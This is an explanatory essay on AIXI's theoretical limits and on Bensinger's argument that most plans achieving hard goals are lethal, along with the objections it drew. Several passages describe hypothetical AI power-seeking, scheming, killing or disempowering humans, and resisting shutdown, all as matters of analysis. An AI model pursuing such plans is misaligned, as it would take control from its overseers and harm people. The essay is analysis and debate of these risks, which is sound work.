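A variant of the example shows why AIXI explores. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever gives either 1 on every pull, with probability 0.4, or nothing on every pull. With one pull, left is better, with an expected reward of 0.5 against 0.4. With two pulls, choosing left twice gives 1.0, while trying right and then choosing the better lever gives an expected 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. AIXI therefore gives up 0.1 of expected reward on the first pull to learn about the right lever, without needing curiosity as a separate goal. However, it explores only when it expects the information to gain it more reward than it gives up by exploring, which turns out to be a serious weakness.

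### How plan space grows

An agent that chooses one of 10 actions at each of 20 steps has 10^20 fixed action sequences to compare. A computer that scored a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years. If the agent also sees one bit after each action, it has to plan for 2^20 − 1 situations, which makes 10^1,048,575 possible policies.

Working backwards, as in the lever example, avoids checking every plan one at a time because it discards poor continuations early. The tree of possible futures has only 20^20 branches, or about 10^26. But Hutter had far larger agents in mind. His rough figures are a lifetime of about four billion cycles and 2^65,536 possible combinations of action and input in each cycle, so the agent could never try more than a tiny fraction of them. The agent would also need a probability for every branch from the universal prior, which no program can compute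 exactly.

The equation specifies the highest-scoring policy but gives no practical way to find it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Hutter, observes that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in chess and in virtually every other domain beyond toy problems. The gains have come from ways to search less, such as better prior assumptions, rules of thumb and learned estimates of how good a position is. A real system that plans well will therefore consider only a small, biased sample of the possible plans, so its behavior depends on how it samples plans as well as on how it scores them.

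### Why good prediction does not guarantee good action

The convergence results for Solomonoff induction also apply to AIXI's forecasts of what it will observe. Hutter's proof, which treats the actions as "pure spectators", shows that AIXI's forecasts of what follows converge on the true probabilities whatever it does, provided that the environment is computable. Hutter adds that this is not enough to make AIXI's behaviour converge on the best behaviour.

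A planner also needs to predict the results of actions it will not take. To choose a left lever over a right one, AIXI must estimate the reward from pulling the right lever, and if it never pulls that lever, no observation will correct the estimate. A pure predictor doesn't have this problem because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted.

In the first of Hutter's two examples, the agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where the reward is 1 forever, or to hell, where it is 0 forever. There are two such worlds, and they differ only in which action leads where. Both have very short programs, but whichever action an agent takes first, it ends up in hell in one of them. A predictor that is unlucky at the start loses a few bits and can then predict perfectly. The agent in hell also predicts perfectly, but its reward stays at 0.

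The second example has no traps, but only one of many possible actions earns a reward, as with a password. With 2^20 possible passwords, any guessing method needs about a million attempts for some of them. Describing the password takes only about 20 bits, so a predictor that repeatedly watched someone type it would make only around 20 serious mistakes before learning it. The predictor sees the right answer after each mistake, while the agent learns only that one more guess was wrong. The limit on errors therefore rises from about K for the predictor to about 2^K for the agent, where K is the complexity of the environment. In the large environments that Hutter had in mind, the agent's lifetime would end long before it reached that limit.

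In 2003 Hutter still expected AIXI to be universally optimal, though he labelled this a claim rather than a theorem. Laurent Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense. A more damaging result followed in 2015.

### Machines that make AIXI behave badly

Changing the universal machine increases a Solomonoff predictor's total loss by at most a fixed number of bits. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI has no such guarantee. Its main construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy.

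A prior can be chosen that makes AIXI do nothing. It gives about 99% of its weight to a world that behaves exactly as AIXI's ordinary mixture predicts while the agent does nothing, but gives no further reward once the agent does anything else. The other 1% or so goes to the ordinary mixture. If rewards average between 0 and 1, any action other than doing nothing has a 99% chance of bringing no reward from then on, so its expected value is below 0.01. AIXI will do nothing for as long as it expects doing nothing to bring an average reward above 0.01, even if the true environment would give a reward of 1 at every step for acting.

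The new prior is still universal, because the 1% share keeps every computable hypothesis in the mixture. While the agent obeys, the threatening world and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so no evidence shifts weight from one to the other. Because the agent never disobeys, it can't learn that it is wrong about what would happen if it did, even though its predictions about what it does observe are sound.

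The two machines are also close by the usual measure, since a program written for the ordinary machine needs only about seven extra bits to run on the bad one. In prediction, that penalty would hardly matter. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's thesis of the following year, concludes, however, that for AIXI "there can be no invariance theorem".

AIXI can do badly even at prediction when it predicts for reward. In 2012 Hutter thought it natural to expect that AIXI would be an optimal predictor if it earned a reward for each correct bit. But a policy that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 on average, which is well above 0.01, so a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow that policy and predict worse than a coin toss. The exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward, because the prospect of later punishment can't deter it.

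The result is stronger for an agent with a finite lifetime, because for any policy, some universal prior makes it the only optimal one. What AIXI would do is therefore undefined until someone specifies the universal machine. This affects arguments about AI risk that start from AIXI. For example, the claim that AIXI would gather resources depends heavily on the assumption that its prior is reasonable.

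One objection is that these machines are contrived, because somebody has to build the dogma into them. Leike and Hutter agree that we should call them unnatural, but they have no definition of a natural machine. One attempt they describe, ranking machines by how easily they simulate one another, failed because no stable ranking exists. Any Bayesian agent whose environment reacts to it has the same weakness as AIXI, because it relies on its prior about actions it hasn't tried and won't try them if that prior is pessimistic enough.

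Forcing the agent to explore helps but can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that adds exploration to AIXI and whose average performance approaches the best possible on any machine. To achieve this, it must take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The standard of success is also weak because it compares the agent with the best it could still do from its current position, so an agent that falls into an inescapable trap meets it easily.

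A commenter in the forum discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* proposed a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try many different outputs. This would refute the threat in the example, since the agent would disobey and find that nothing terrible happened. But it would not refute a threat that takes effect only after the operator stops overriding the controls. As with prediction, for any fixed amount of data, there is some prior that the data would not overturn.

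### Versions that can run

Hutter first addressed AIXI's incomputability with AIXItl, which considers only programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. It admits only programs proven never to overestimate their reward, since otherwise a program could get its action chosen by giving an inflated estimate. Hutter argues that AIXItl is superior to any other agent within the same limits. It needs about t × 2^l steps per cycle, which for a limit of 1,000 bits is t multiplied by a 302-digit number.

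The Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI, which appeared around 2010, could run on a real computer. It replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models from data compression. It also sampled possible futures at random instead of searching the full tree, using a method that had worked well in computer Go. A single agent learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without knowing the rules. Hutter wrote in 2012 that it would be sensational if one algorithm could learn hundreds of arcade games in this way. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that theory of this kind has not been the main driver of modern AI.

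### AIXI as the top of a scale

AIXI is now used mainly as a reference point. Yudkowsky (2015) calls it the "perfect rolling sphere" of the theory of advanced agents, after the frictionless objects in physics exercises. He considers it unrealistic but thinks people must be able to picture it to follow the more complicated cases.

The most formal version of this idea is the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, which Hutter published with Shane Legg in 2007. It scores a policy by its average performance over all computable environments:

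intelligence of a policy = Σ 2^(−K of the environment) × expected reward in that environment

Simple environments count for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, because its policy is the one that maximises this sum.

Genewein and colleagues use the measure to place future systems on a single continuum. They put human-level AI at roughly the ability of a median person, and count a system as superintelligent if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. AIXI is at the far end, as a limit that real systems can approach but never reach. The researchers note that no agent earns a higher average reward than AIXI under the universal prior, although AIXI does not earn the most in every environment and a specialised system may beat it on a particular benchmark.

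That average depends on the choice of machine. AIXI gets the top score only if the scale and the agent use the same machine. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score, and that under some choice of machine, an agent that does nothing scores nearly perfectly. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest training a predictor on as much interesting data as possible, so that the data in effect determines the machine. This is a sensible way to build a system, but the scale would then measure intelligence relative to the world the data came from, making it less universal than its name implies.

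We also can't infer much about how an agent works from a high score. When later rewards count for less and less, as in Leike and Hutter's version of the measure, a lookup table can score almost as well as AIXI without doing any planning. The table would have to list what AIXI would do in every situation for a long enough initial period, so it would be absurdly large. Kim and Lee define a universal agent called AIQI that has no model of its environment and does not simulate futures. For each available action, it predicts its own future reward using a mixture of predictors much like Solomonoff's. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally a random one. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's performance eventually comes as close as we like to the best still available, if its hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards.

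AIQI still uses argmax search, but only over single actions. With 10 actions, it compares 10 numbers, while AIXI compares 10^1,048,575 policies in the earlier example. So, at least in theory, an agent can behave near-optimally in the long run without searching over plans. Someone who expects a superintelligent agent to search through a vast number of plans needs a further reason, such as evidence about how people will build and train such systems.

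### Any goal, and goals other than reward

AIXI's equation doesn't restrict what the agent is rewarded for. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong uses this to defend the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who formulated the thesis, meant it as a claim about which agents are possible, and Armstrong narrows it further. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid, and goals too complicated for the agent to keep track of.

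Armstrong argues that we can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal and give that signal to AIXI, so an ideal agent exists for each such goal, though only mathematically. To extend the argument to agents that could physically exist, he imagines giving the ideal agent the job of designing an AI that would run in our world and pursue the same goal. If it can succeed, a capable real-world agent with that goal is possible. Anyone who denies this must hold that no designer could create such an AI, however intelligent and well supplied, and that a human society with a million years and a strong incentive to try would also fail. Armstrong considers these claims extraordinarily strong.

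The result about bad machines barely weakens his argument, although it does weaken his claim that AIXI is the best possible agent. He needs only one capable agent for each goal, so he can pick a machine on which AIXI performs well. He also offers a substitute for AIXI, a supercomputer outside the universe that knows the laws of physics and advises an obedient agent inside it.

The weaker point is the pairing of goals with rewards. An agent that maximises a signal pursues the goal only while doing so also maximises the signal. Armstrong sets aside the difficulties of measuring a goal, and whether they matter depends on what AIXI would do to its reward channel. In any case, he claims only that such agents can exist, which gives no probability that a particular training method will produce one with bad goals. He writes that the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence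 does not guarantee good goals.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) remove the reward signal, partly because they are concerned that an agent which maximises reward would seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards those creators chose to give. Their version of AIXI has a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete history of actions and observations. Total reward is one of many possible utility functions. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility.

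Some utility functions leave an agent with no optimal policy. Suppose an agent receives utility 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and 0 if it never presses it. Waiting one more step always yields slightly more utility, but waiting forever yields none, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the far future can change a history's utility only slightly. They prove that an optimal policy then always exists.

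They also have to decide how to treat hypotheses that stop making predictions, like the program that prints 01 and then runs forever without printing anything more. One reading is that the agent dies at that point, so the utility function must give a value to a life that ends early. In one of their examples, a risky action gives twice the reward of a safe one but carries a 50% chance of ending everything each time. If each step's reward counts half as much as the one before, always taking the risk is worth 2/3 and always playing safe is worth 1. The other reading is that the hypothesis makes no prediction about what comes next. For this reading, they explore a rule that assumes the worst continuation, though they admit that ignorance alone does not justify such pessimism. For ordinary rewards that are never negative and can be zero, the two readings give the same values, because the worst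 that can follow is no further reward, as in death.

This gives designers a far wider choice of goals, but the new agent still selects the highest-scoring of all policies. Its utility function depends only on what the agent does and observes, so any goal about the outside world has to be expressed in terms of the agent's inputs and outputs.

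## The argument that most plans for hard goals are dangerous

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, argues in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that nearly all the plans that would achieve a sufficiently hard goal are lethal, whoever draws them up. If he is right, it hardly matters whether a future AI is an agent or has any wishes. AIXI scores every plan and follows the best one, and people who worry about such an agent tend to ask what it would be trying to achieve. Bensinger thinks they should look at the plans instead.

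### A plan drawn at random

Bensinger's example of a hard goal is fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer at more than its natural speed. In numbered form, his argument is:

1. Draw a plan at random from all the plans that someone could write in an existing formal language, with short plans more likely than long ones. Assume only that carrying it out would produce fast whole-brain emulation.
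2. The goal is so hard that success usually takes a great deal of knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things.
3. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats.
4. Humans are both. Our bodies, food, air and water are usable matter, and we might build a rival AI with a different plan.
5. So pressing a button to carry out the plan would almost certainly kill everyone.
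6. Machine learning is on course to produce systems that are more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses.

Bensinger accepts that some successful plans are harmless but thinks the vast majority aren't. He believes we underrate the danger because nearly every impressive plan we have seen came from humans, who share most of their values and ways of thinking. In a footnote, he grants that neither random plans nor human plans are a very good approximation of what machine learning produces.

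The usual thesis of instrumental convergence is about goals. *Instrumental convergence* defines it as the observation that very different goals can lead to very similar strategies, and gives the example of a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. Even if we didn't know what the machine was for, we could tell that technologically advanced aliens had built it, because so many purposes would call for something like it. Bensinger applies the thesis to plans, considering all the ways of reaching a single goal.

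### An oracle that only lists plans

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes a similar argument about an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, paraphrased a conversation with him in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* Wentworth imagines asking the oracle for a plan to cure cancer. If we ranked all possible plans by how likely they are to work, he argues, most of the promising ones would involve acquiring resources, and most of those would do so in ways that are bad for people. Choosing actions by their consequences takes few bits to specify, while human values take many. An honest oracle could therefore give us a disastrous plan even if it had no goals of its own.

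Raemon gives two reasons why a researcher may fail to find a good plan by reading the plans and throwing out the unfriendly ones. The researcher may not be able to tell which plans are unfriendly, and may have to read an enormous number before reaching a good one. Wentworth agrees, and thinks people wrongly picture asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable. In his view, the space of plans is exponentially large and most of it is useless or hostile.

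A commenter added that the world is too unpredictable for anyone to write out a complete plan in advance. For a research programme of 40 experiments with two possible results each, the plan would need about a trillion branches, and someone would have to work out beforehand what each surprising result implied. A useful oracle would therefore either recommend running some other reasoning system, which would respond to results as they came in, or ask for the results itself and suggest one step at a time. Either way, the safety of the project depends on an active reasoner. (The commenter allowed that a cure for cancer might be an exception, if a huge amount of fast trial and error would find it.) This counts against the idea that oracles are safe by nature, but it also makes the argument depend on an AI again, which Bensinger had tried to avoid.

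### Counting the bits

Bensinger doesn't say exactly how the weight of a plan should fall with its length. If we use the same rule as in the universal prior, a plan's weight is 2^(−length), and his claim is that this ratio is close to 1:

lethal share = (total weight of lethal successful plans) / (total weight of all successful plans)

The value depends on small differences in length, as some invented cases show.

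| Successful plans | Lethal share |
|---|---|
| One lethal plan, and one harmless plan 10 bits longer | 99.9% |
| One lethal plan and one harmless plan of equal length | 50% |
| One harmless plan, and one lethal plan 5 bits longer | 3% |
| One harmless plan, and 32 lethal plans each 5 bits longer | 50% |
| One harmless plan, and 1,000 lethal plans each 5 bits longer | 97% |

If making a plan harmless adds ten bits to its description, little more than one character of text, lethal plans have almost all the weight. If seizing resources adds five bits instead, a single lethal plan has about 3% of the weight, and it takes more than 32 such plans to outweigh the safe one. Nobody has estimated the real numbers for whole-brain emulation or any similar goal.

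The size of the gap also affects how many of the oracle's plans a researcher would have to read to find a harmless one. With a gap of 10 bits, about one draw in 1,025 is harmless, so a patient team that could recognise a harmless plan would find one. With a gap of 100 bits, the team would have to read about 10^30 plans.

### Whether lethal plans are the short ones

In the comments on Bensinger's post, one reader asks why lethal plans should dominate if we weight plans only by length and consider only those that succeed. A fully worked-out plan that takes over the world might well be more complex than one that only does the task. The reader guesses Bensinger's reasoning is that lethal plans are more likely to work, so more minor variations of them work too. As the table shows, the additional variations help only if there are enough of them to make up for the extra length.

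The variations also have to be real alternatives. If we add 5 irrelevant bits to a lethal plan, we get 32 versions of it, but each weighs 1/32 as much, so their total weight is unchanged. Robustness would increase the total. Suppose a lethal plan that controls vast resources still works when we change many of its details, while a frugal plan fails if a single step is wrong. Then fewer bits of the lethal plan have to be right, and its variants together can outweigh the frugal plan even if each one is longer.

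Uncertainty about the world may give the lethal plans another advantage. If we don't know whether a plan will work, we should multiply its weight by its chance of success. Suppose the single lethal plan that is 5 bits longer than the harmless plan always works.

- If the harmless plan works half the time, the lethal share rises only from 3% to 6%.
- If the harmless plan works one time in a million, the lethal share is above 99.99%.

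Doubling a plan's chance of success offsets one extra bit of length, and multiplying it by a million offsets about 20. Bensinger's argument is therefore much stronger for goals that are nearly hopeless without enormous resources than for goals that are merely difficult. The same reader points out that even this version of the argument assumes a search for the plan most likely to succeed. A system that took the first plan that looked good enough might choose very differently, depending on which plans it tended to generate first.

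Wentworth's remark about human values is a different argument for a gap in length, and it doesn't apply to every plan. A harmless plan doesn't have to describe what people value. A chess program, for example, contains nothing about human welfare and is harmless because it only moves pieces. A plan needs such a description to be harmless when it includes a powerful reasoner that will face choices its designer didn't foresee. The difficulty with long research programmes would lead us to expect plans of this kind.

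Another commenter agreed with Bensinger's conclusion because short plans that achieve something so hard would probably consist of running some sketchy Python program and following its output, and the program would turn out to be an extremely capable and alien AI. The commenter called the argument "mostly circular", because the dangerous AI is hidden inside the plan. Bensinger replied that this only adds a step to the explanation of how a random plan destroys the world. He said he talks about plans because people tend to picture a dangerous program as something like a lion, which is safe in a cage, and so they propose an AI that recommends actions without carrying them out. If the actions themselves are dangerous, having humans carry them out doesn't help.

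That is a good reply to the charge of circularity. But if short successful plans work by starting up an AI, then whether they kill everyone depends on what the AI does with its abilities. We therefore still have to ask which goals such an AI would have, a question that counting plans was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Which language?

Bensinger says that any existing formal language will do. But program lengths depend on the language, just as they depend on the universal machine. Switching languages can change them by thousands of bits, and a gap of 10 bits is enough to make the lethal share 99.9%. Using a different language could therefore turn a large lethal share into a small one.

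Harmlessness plausibly takes a long description in any ordinary programming language with nothing else attached, because such languages have no particular bias towards human welfare. This is much less clear if we measure length from Ebtekar and colleagues' vantage point, where a reference to what people would find acceptable might be as short as "Text of Hamlet".

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, pressed this point in the same comment thread. He asked why weighting plans by their length in a formal language should describe what training favours, and why it should describe training better than it describes human learning. Without an answer, the ratio is only a fact about that formal language, which no AI has to use.

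### Whether success requires killing anyone

*But why would the AI kill us?* gives a reason to expect that a plan that takes control of the world would also kill people, though it might not. It argues that taking humans apart for materials sounds much easier than monitoring them so closely that they could never build a competing superintelligence.

A commenter on that post disputes the arithmetic, arguing that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion. For humanity today, a trillionth would be about $100 a year. The commenter argues that with so little at stake, even a very slight preference for keeping humans alive, or for killing them, would outweigh the value of the resources they take up. The commenter who called Bensinger's argument circular also expected that a successful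 plan would take over the world but not necessarily kill everyone.

If the arithmetic is right, sparing humanity barely reduces a plan's chance of success, so the share of plans that kill people depends mainly on how many bits it takes to specify this restraint. That share could still be large, because a plan that ignores people could kill them as a side effect. But the claim that "humans are resources and threats" is a weaker reason to expect killing than it first seems, and a somewhat better reason to expect that people would lose control.

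Thorstad (2026) raises a related objection about agents in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

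A plan drawn at random isn't limited by such scruples, so Thorstad's objection doesn't apply to the first five steps of Bensinger's argument. It does apply to the sixth, which compares AI systems to random plans. Thorstad thinks that current systems already understand moral limits better than the argument allows. He told OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, citing the harm. This shows that the model, unlike a process that picks plans at random, could recognise a terrible plan when someone described it, but it is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do when acting on its own.

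### What "most plans" leaves out

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on where instrumental convergence comes from, thinks Bensinger's argument needs assumptions about the AI. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner (2026) uses the name "success-conditioned convergence" for Bensinger's claim that most plans that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. Instrumental convergence, by contrast, is the claim that most *goals* give an AI reason to take similar actions, such as seeking power.

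"Most plans" has no meaning until someone chooses a probability distribution over plans. Turner argues that this choice is already an assumption about how an AI comes up with plans and picks between them, which he calls its psychology. Two AIs with the same possible plans will choose different ones if one is averse to lying and the other hates people.

He accounts for the world's part in the danger with the alignment tax, which is the chance of success that an AI gives up by considering only safe plans. Suppose the best plan of any kind has a 90% chance of working and the best safe plan has a 60% chance. The tax is then 30 percentage points, whatever the AI is like, but whether the AI will accept the lower chance depends on the AI. If the goal were to torture everyone forever, no safe plan would exist, and the danger would come from the task. If safe plans were easy to find, all the danger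 would come from the AI. Bensinger's examples fall between these two cases.

A commenter on Turner's article accepted the logic but thought it missed what makes the claim interesting. The commenter's example was two equal containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. Anyone who closes the door will fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, and the best short explanation is that almost no arrangements of the particles are that lopsided. That explanation is still good even though a device that tracked the particles and worked the door extremely fast could beat the odds. In the same way, "most programs that produce a mind-uploading device also kill humanity" might be the right first explanation of why a particular AI would kill humanity. The commenter claimed only that Turner hadn't shown that the two cases differ, not that they are alike.

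People close doors without regard to where the particles are, so the number of arrangements predicts the result. Developers train AI systems by observing their behaviour and adjusting them, so training is a little like the device at the door. But training only corrects behaviour that somebody sees and scores. Turner himself allows that a more modest conjecture may be true, that systems trained very hard for success will by default pick dangerous plans, in large part because there are so many of them.

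### Whether training resembles a random draw

Pope mainly objected to the step from plans to machine learning. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which changes a network's parameters in small steps that reduce its errors. Pope called Bensinger's picture of this process "wildly wrong", because gradient descent doesn't pick at random from all the parameter settings that produce few errors.

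One reply in the thread was that a bias towards some settings still leaves a random draw, only with a different prior. Another commenter cited evidence that gradient descent has much the same biases as trying random settings until one happens to work well. Pope answered that one can describe any training process as a draw from some prior. To reach a conclusion about doom, Bensinger would have to say what the prior is and how it differs from that of human learning. (Researchers have measured some of these biases in real networks.)

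A commenter called dxu asked why the details should matter if the prior is different from ours, since an arbitrary prior is unlikely to produce the plans we would make. Pope replied that people's learning biases also differ, as with patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons have disconnected, without making their values alien, and that training on human data gives networks somewhat human-like biases. A third commenter agreed with dxu and suggested arguing instead that human biology and culture shape human plans, and that neural networks lack much of that background, so their plans will differ from ours far more than ours differ from each other's.

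This version is easier to believe than the original because it doesn't depend on a formal language or on the lengths of plans, but it also proves less. A system can plan in very unfamiliar ways without planning to kill anyone, so we would still need to know how much of the weight is on lethal plans.

### An inductor full of humans

Later in the thread, a commenter who had argued since 2015 that brains and deep learning systems are essentially alike said that language models are "not alien at all", since they learn from records of human thought. A critic objected that a Solomonoff inductor would learn from the same data, with much the same objective and with perfect Bayesian updating, yet nobody would call it human-like.

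The first commenter replied that an inductor with unlimited computing power would recreate actual human brains. Its hypotheses cover every computable world, including worlds with people in them, so reading its predicted text would be like reading text that real people wrote in universes close to ours. On this view, if we asked the inductor for a plan, it might give us the plan a human would write. The critic answered that the model could contain humans without those humans producing the plans.

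Who is right depends on how we use the inductor. If we use it only to continue a document that a person began, its best hypotheses will include the process that wrote the document, and its continuation will read like that person's work. AIXI instead uses the simulated people to help forecast what each action would lead to, then picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The first commenter conceded something close to this, noting that AIXI agents with different rewards would share a single model of the world and might still kill each other.

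So a pure predictor could avoid the random draw. Another commenter proposed asking one how a human would achieve the goal and following the predicted plan, and noted that such plans are a very different set from all plans that work. But no human has ever written a working plan for fast whole-brain emulation, so if we ask for text that contains one, we are no longer asking for typical human writing.

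Bensinger expects that an imitator able to meet such a request would be a complex and alien optimiser that happened to be good at imitation. He points out that a system can model clouds well without being a cloud. This is a fair worry about systems with limited computing power, which have to predict people using less computation than simulating them would take. The ideal inductor doesn't need such shortcuts, though its predictions may be untrustworthy for other reasons.

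### What a count can tell us

Pope developed his objection with Nora Belrose in the essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). The essay is mainly about scheming, where an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to pursue others. Some people expect scheming because there seem to be many more possible schemers than honest systems that would do equally well in training. Belrose and Pope parody this argument by reasoning that neural networks should never generalise, because there are many more functions that fit the training data and fail everywhere else than functions that generalise.

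They work it out for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and the network was trained on 992 of them. About 10^430,096,561 functions give the right sum for all 992, and the share of these that are right on even half of the remaining pairs is too small to compute with ordinary tools. The network learned to add anyway. Its success can't be explained by bad networks being impossible to build, because Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. These were usually close to the good networks in parameter space.

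The parody works against anyone who gives every function equal weight, but Bensinger doesn't do that. A count that gave shorter programs more weight would have predicted the right result here, because a program that adds is short, while a typical function that agrees with addition on 992 pairs and gives arbitrary answers on the others takes about 1.4 billion bits to write down. Belrose and Pope have a separate objection to arguments from simplicity. They argue that if "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely things, then it just means "likely", and we can't use our intuitions about which goals are simple to predict which ones training will produce. Sterkenburg's criticism of Occam's razor applies here in much the same way.

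*Counting arguments in AI safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the underlying difficulty. If we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then draw a random chord (a line joining two points of the circle), how likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we specify how to draw the chord.

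A commenter objected that almost every reasonable way of choosing goals at random gives a tiny probability to goals that suit us. If we filled in AIXI's goal with a random string, weighted by length, the commenter would bet at 999,999 to 1 that the agent wouldn't devote itself to building anime catgirls. Friendliness to humans is also a specific goal, and someone would have to build it into the distribution deliberately.

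The post's author replied with an example from biology. Of all the possible strings of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, most would produce a blob of brain and hardly any would produce legs. Yet nearly all the mouse-like animals we know have legs, because evolution selects for them. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that selects as reliably against killing people. The author accepts that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train systems. That seems more reasonable than saying it gives no evidence. When we know nothing about the selection, a very specific demand is a reason for caution, but it can't justify 99.9% confidence.

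The size of the space of possible programs has also been used to argue that superintelligence will never arrive. The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt imagined a Library of Turing that holds every program of up to 10^20 characters. He accepted that the library contains a superintelligent program, but argued that an exhaustive search would never find it, and he doubted that machine learning would find a better way. Häggström (2015), in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, answered that the library has structure. Without structure, nobody could write useful programs, and evolution could never have found the human brain. He compared the assumption of no structure to an argument by William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design, that Darwinian evolution is impossible. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, draws the same parallel between creationist arguments and counting arguments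 about AI. Machine learning has since produced the most capable AI systems, so Häggström's intuition on this point was better than Husfeldt's.

His answer also weakens the comparison between AI systems and random plans. Hitting on a particular 1,000-bit plan, which is about 125 characters long, would take around 10^301 random draws. Anything that finds a working plan for brain emulation must use the structure of the problem, so its plan need not be typical of successful plans. But that structure might itself lead towards danger, because a good search would pick up on the fact that more resources make most projects easier.

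### Changing the goal

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose debates with Yudkowsky had prompted Raemon's dialogue, proposed a simple test in a comment on it. Go through the argument and replace "cure cancer" with another goal. He gave a list:

- A: beat a grandmaster at chess
- B: write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- C: solve the Riemann hypothesis
- D: found a billion-dollar company
- E: cure cancer
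- F: found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- G: take over the USA
- H: solve the alignment problem
- I: take over the galaxy

The reasoning has the same structure for each goal, but it clearly fails for chess, where ordinary programs beat grandmasters without harming anyone. Ngo thought it very likely fails for the poem and guessed that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He granted for the sake of argument that it works for the galaxy. Something must therefore separate curing cancer from chess, but Wentworth doesn't identify it in his argument.

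Several commenters replied that even playing chess could be dangerous. A powerful enough optimiser with no other goal might drug the grandmaster or armour its servers so that nobody could switch it off. Ngo agreed but thought this beside the point. A highly capable misaligned agent is dangerous with almost any task, so we can learn very little about the task from its behaviour. He was asking about the *first* AI that can do each thing. Evolution shaped humans strongly for pursuing goals in the world and hardly at all for abstract thought, so machines might surpass us at science while still comparatively bad at seizing power.

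We now have the answer to one item on his list. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026).

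Ngo guessed right. Mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for more than 160 years, so it was hard by any ordinary standard, and solving it did not require a plan to take over anything. The ratio helps to explain why, because a proof is a string of symbols that a computer can check without anyone acting on it. The lethal share of possible proofs is therefore zero, however we weight them. One commenter had given nearly this explanation for both chess and mathematics, saying that we can restrict the output to moves or proofs and easily verify that nothing in that set causes a catastrophe.

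Some plans for *obtaining* a proof could still be dangerous. A system with access to the world could try to seize computers to help with the calculation, and another commenter had suggested that a capable AI would go after resources before it attacked such a problem. So the proof shows that a task can be extremely hard without being dangerous to solve, as long as we can check the solution in isolation. But the systems that solve such tasks may still be capable of harm. Claude, for example, is a general-purpose model that people also use for work that affects the world.

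Curing cancer is different, since it involves patients, laboratories and money, and nobody can fully check a treatment without trying it on people. Founding a company means competing with others who are trying to win. In tasks like these, taking more resources or getting someone out of the way is often a real option, and the bits needed to rule out harmful plans could matter a great deal. One commenter proposed that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the world. Ngo asked why the threshold for danger should fall at one level of difficulty and entanglement rather than at half that level or ten times higher.

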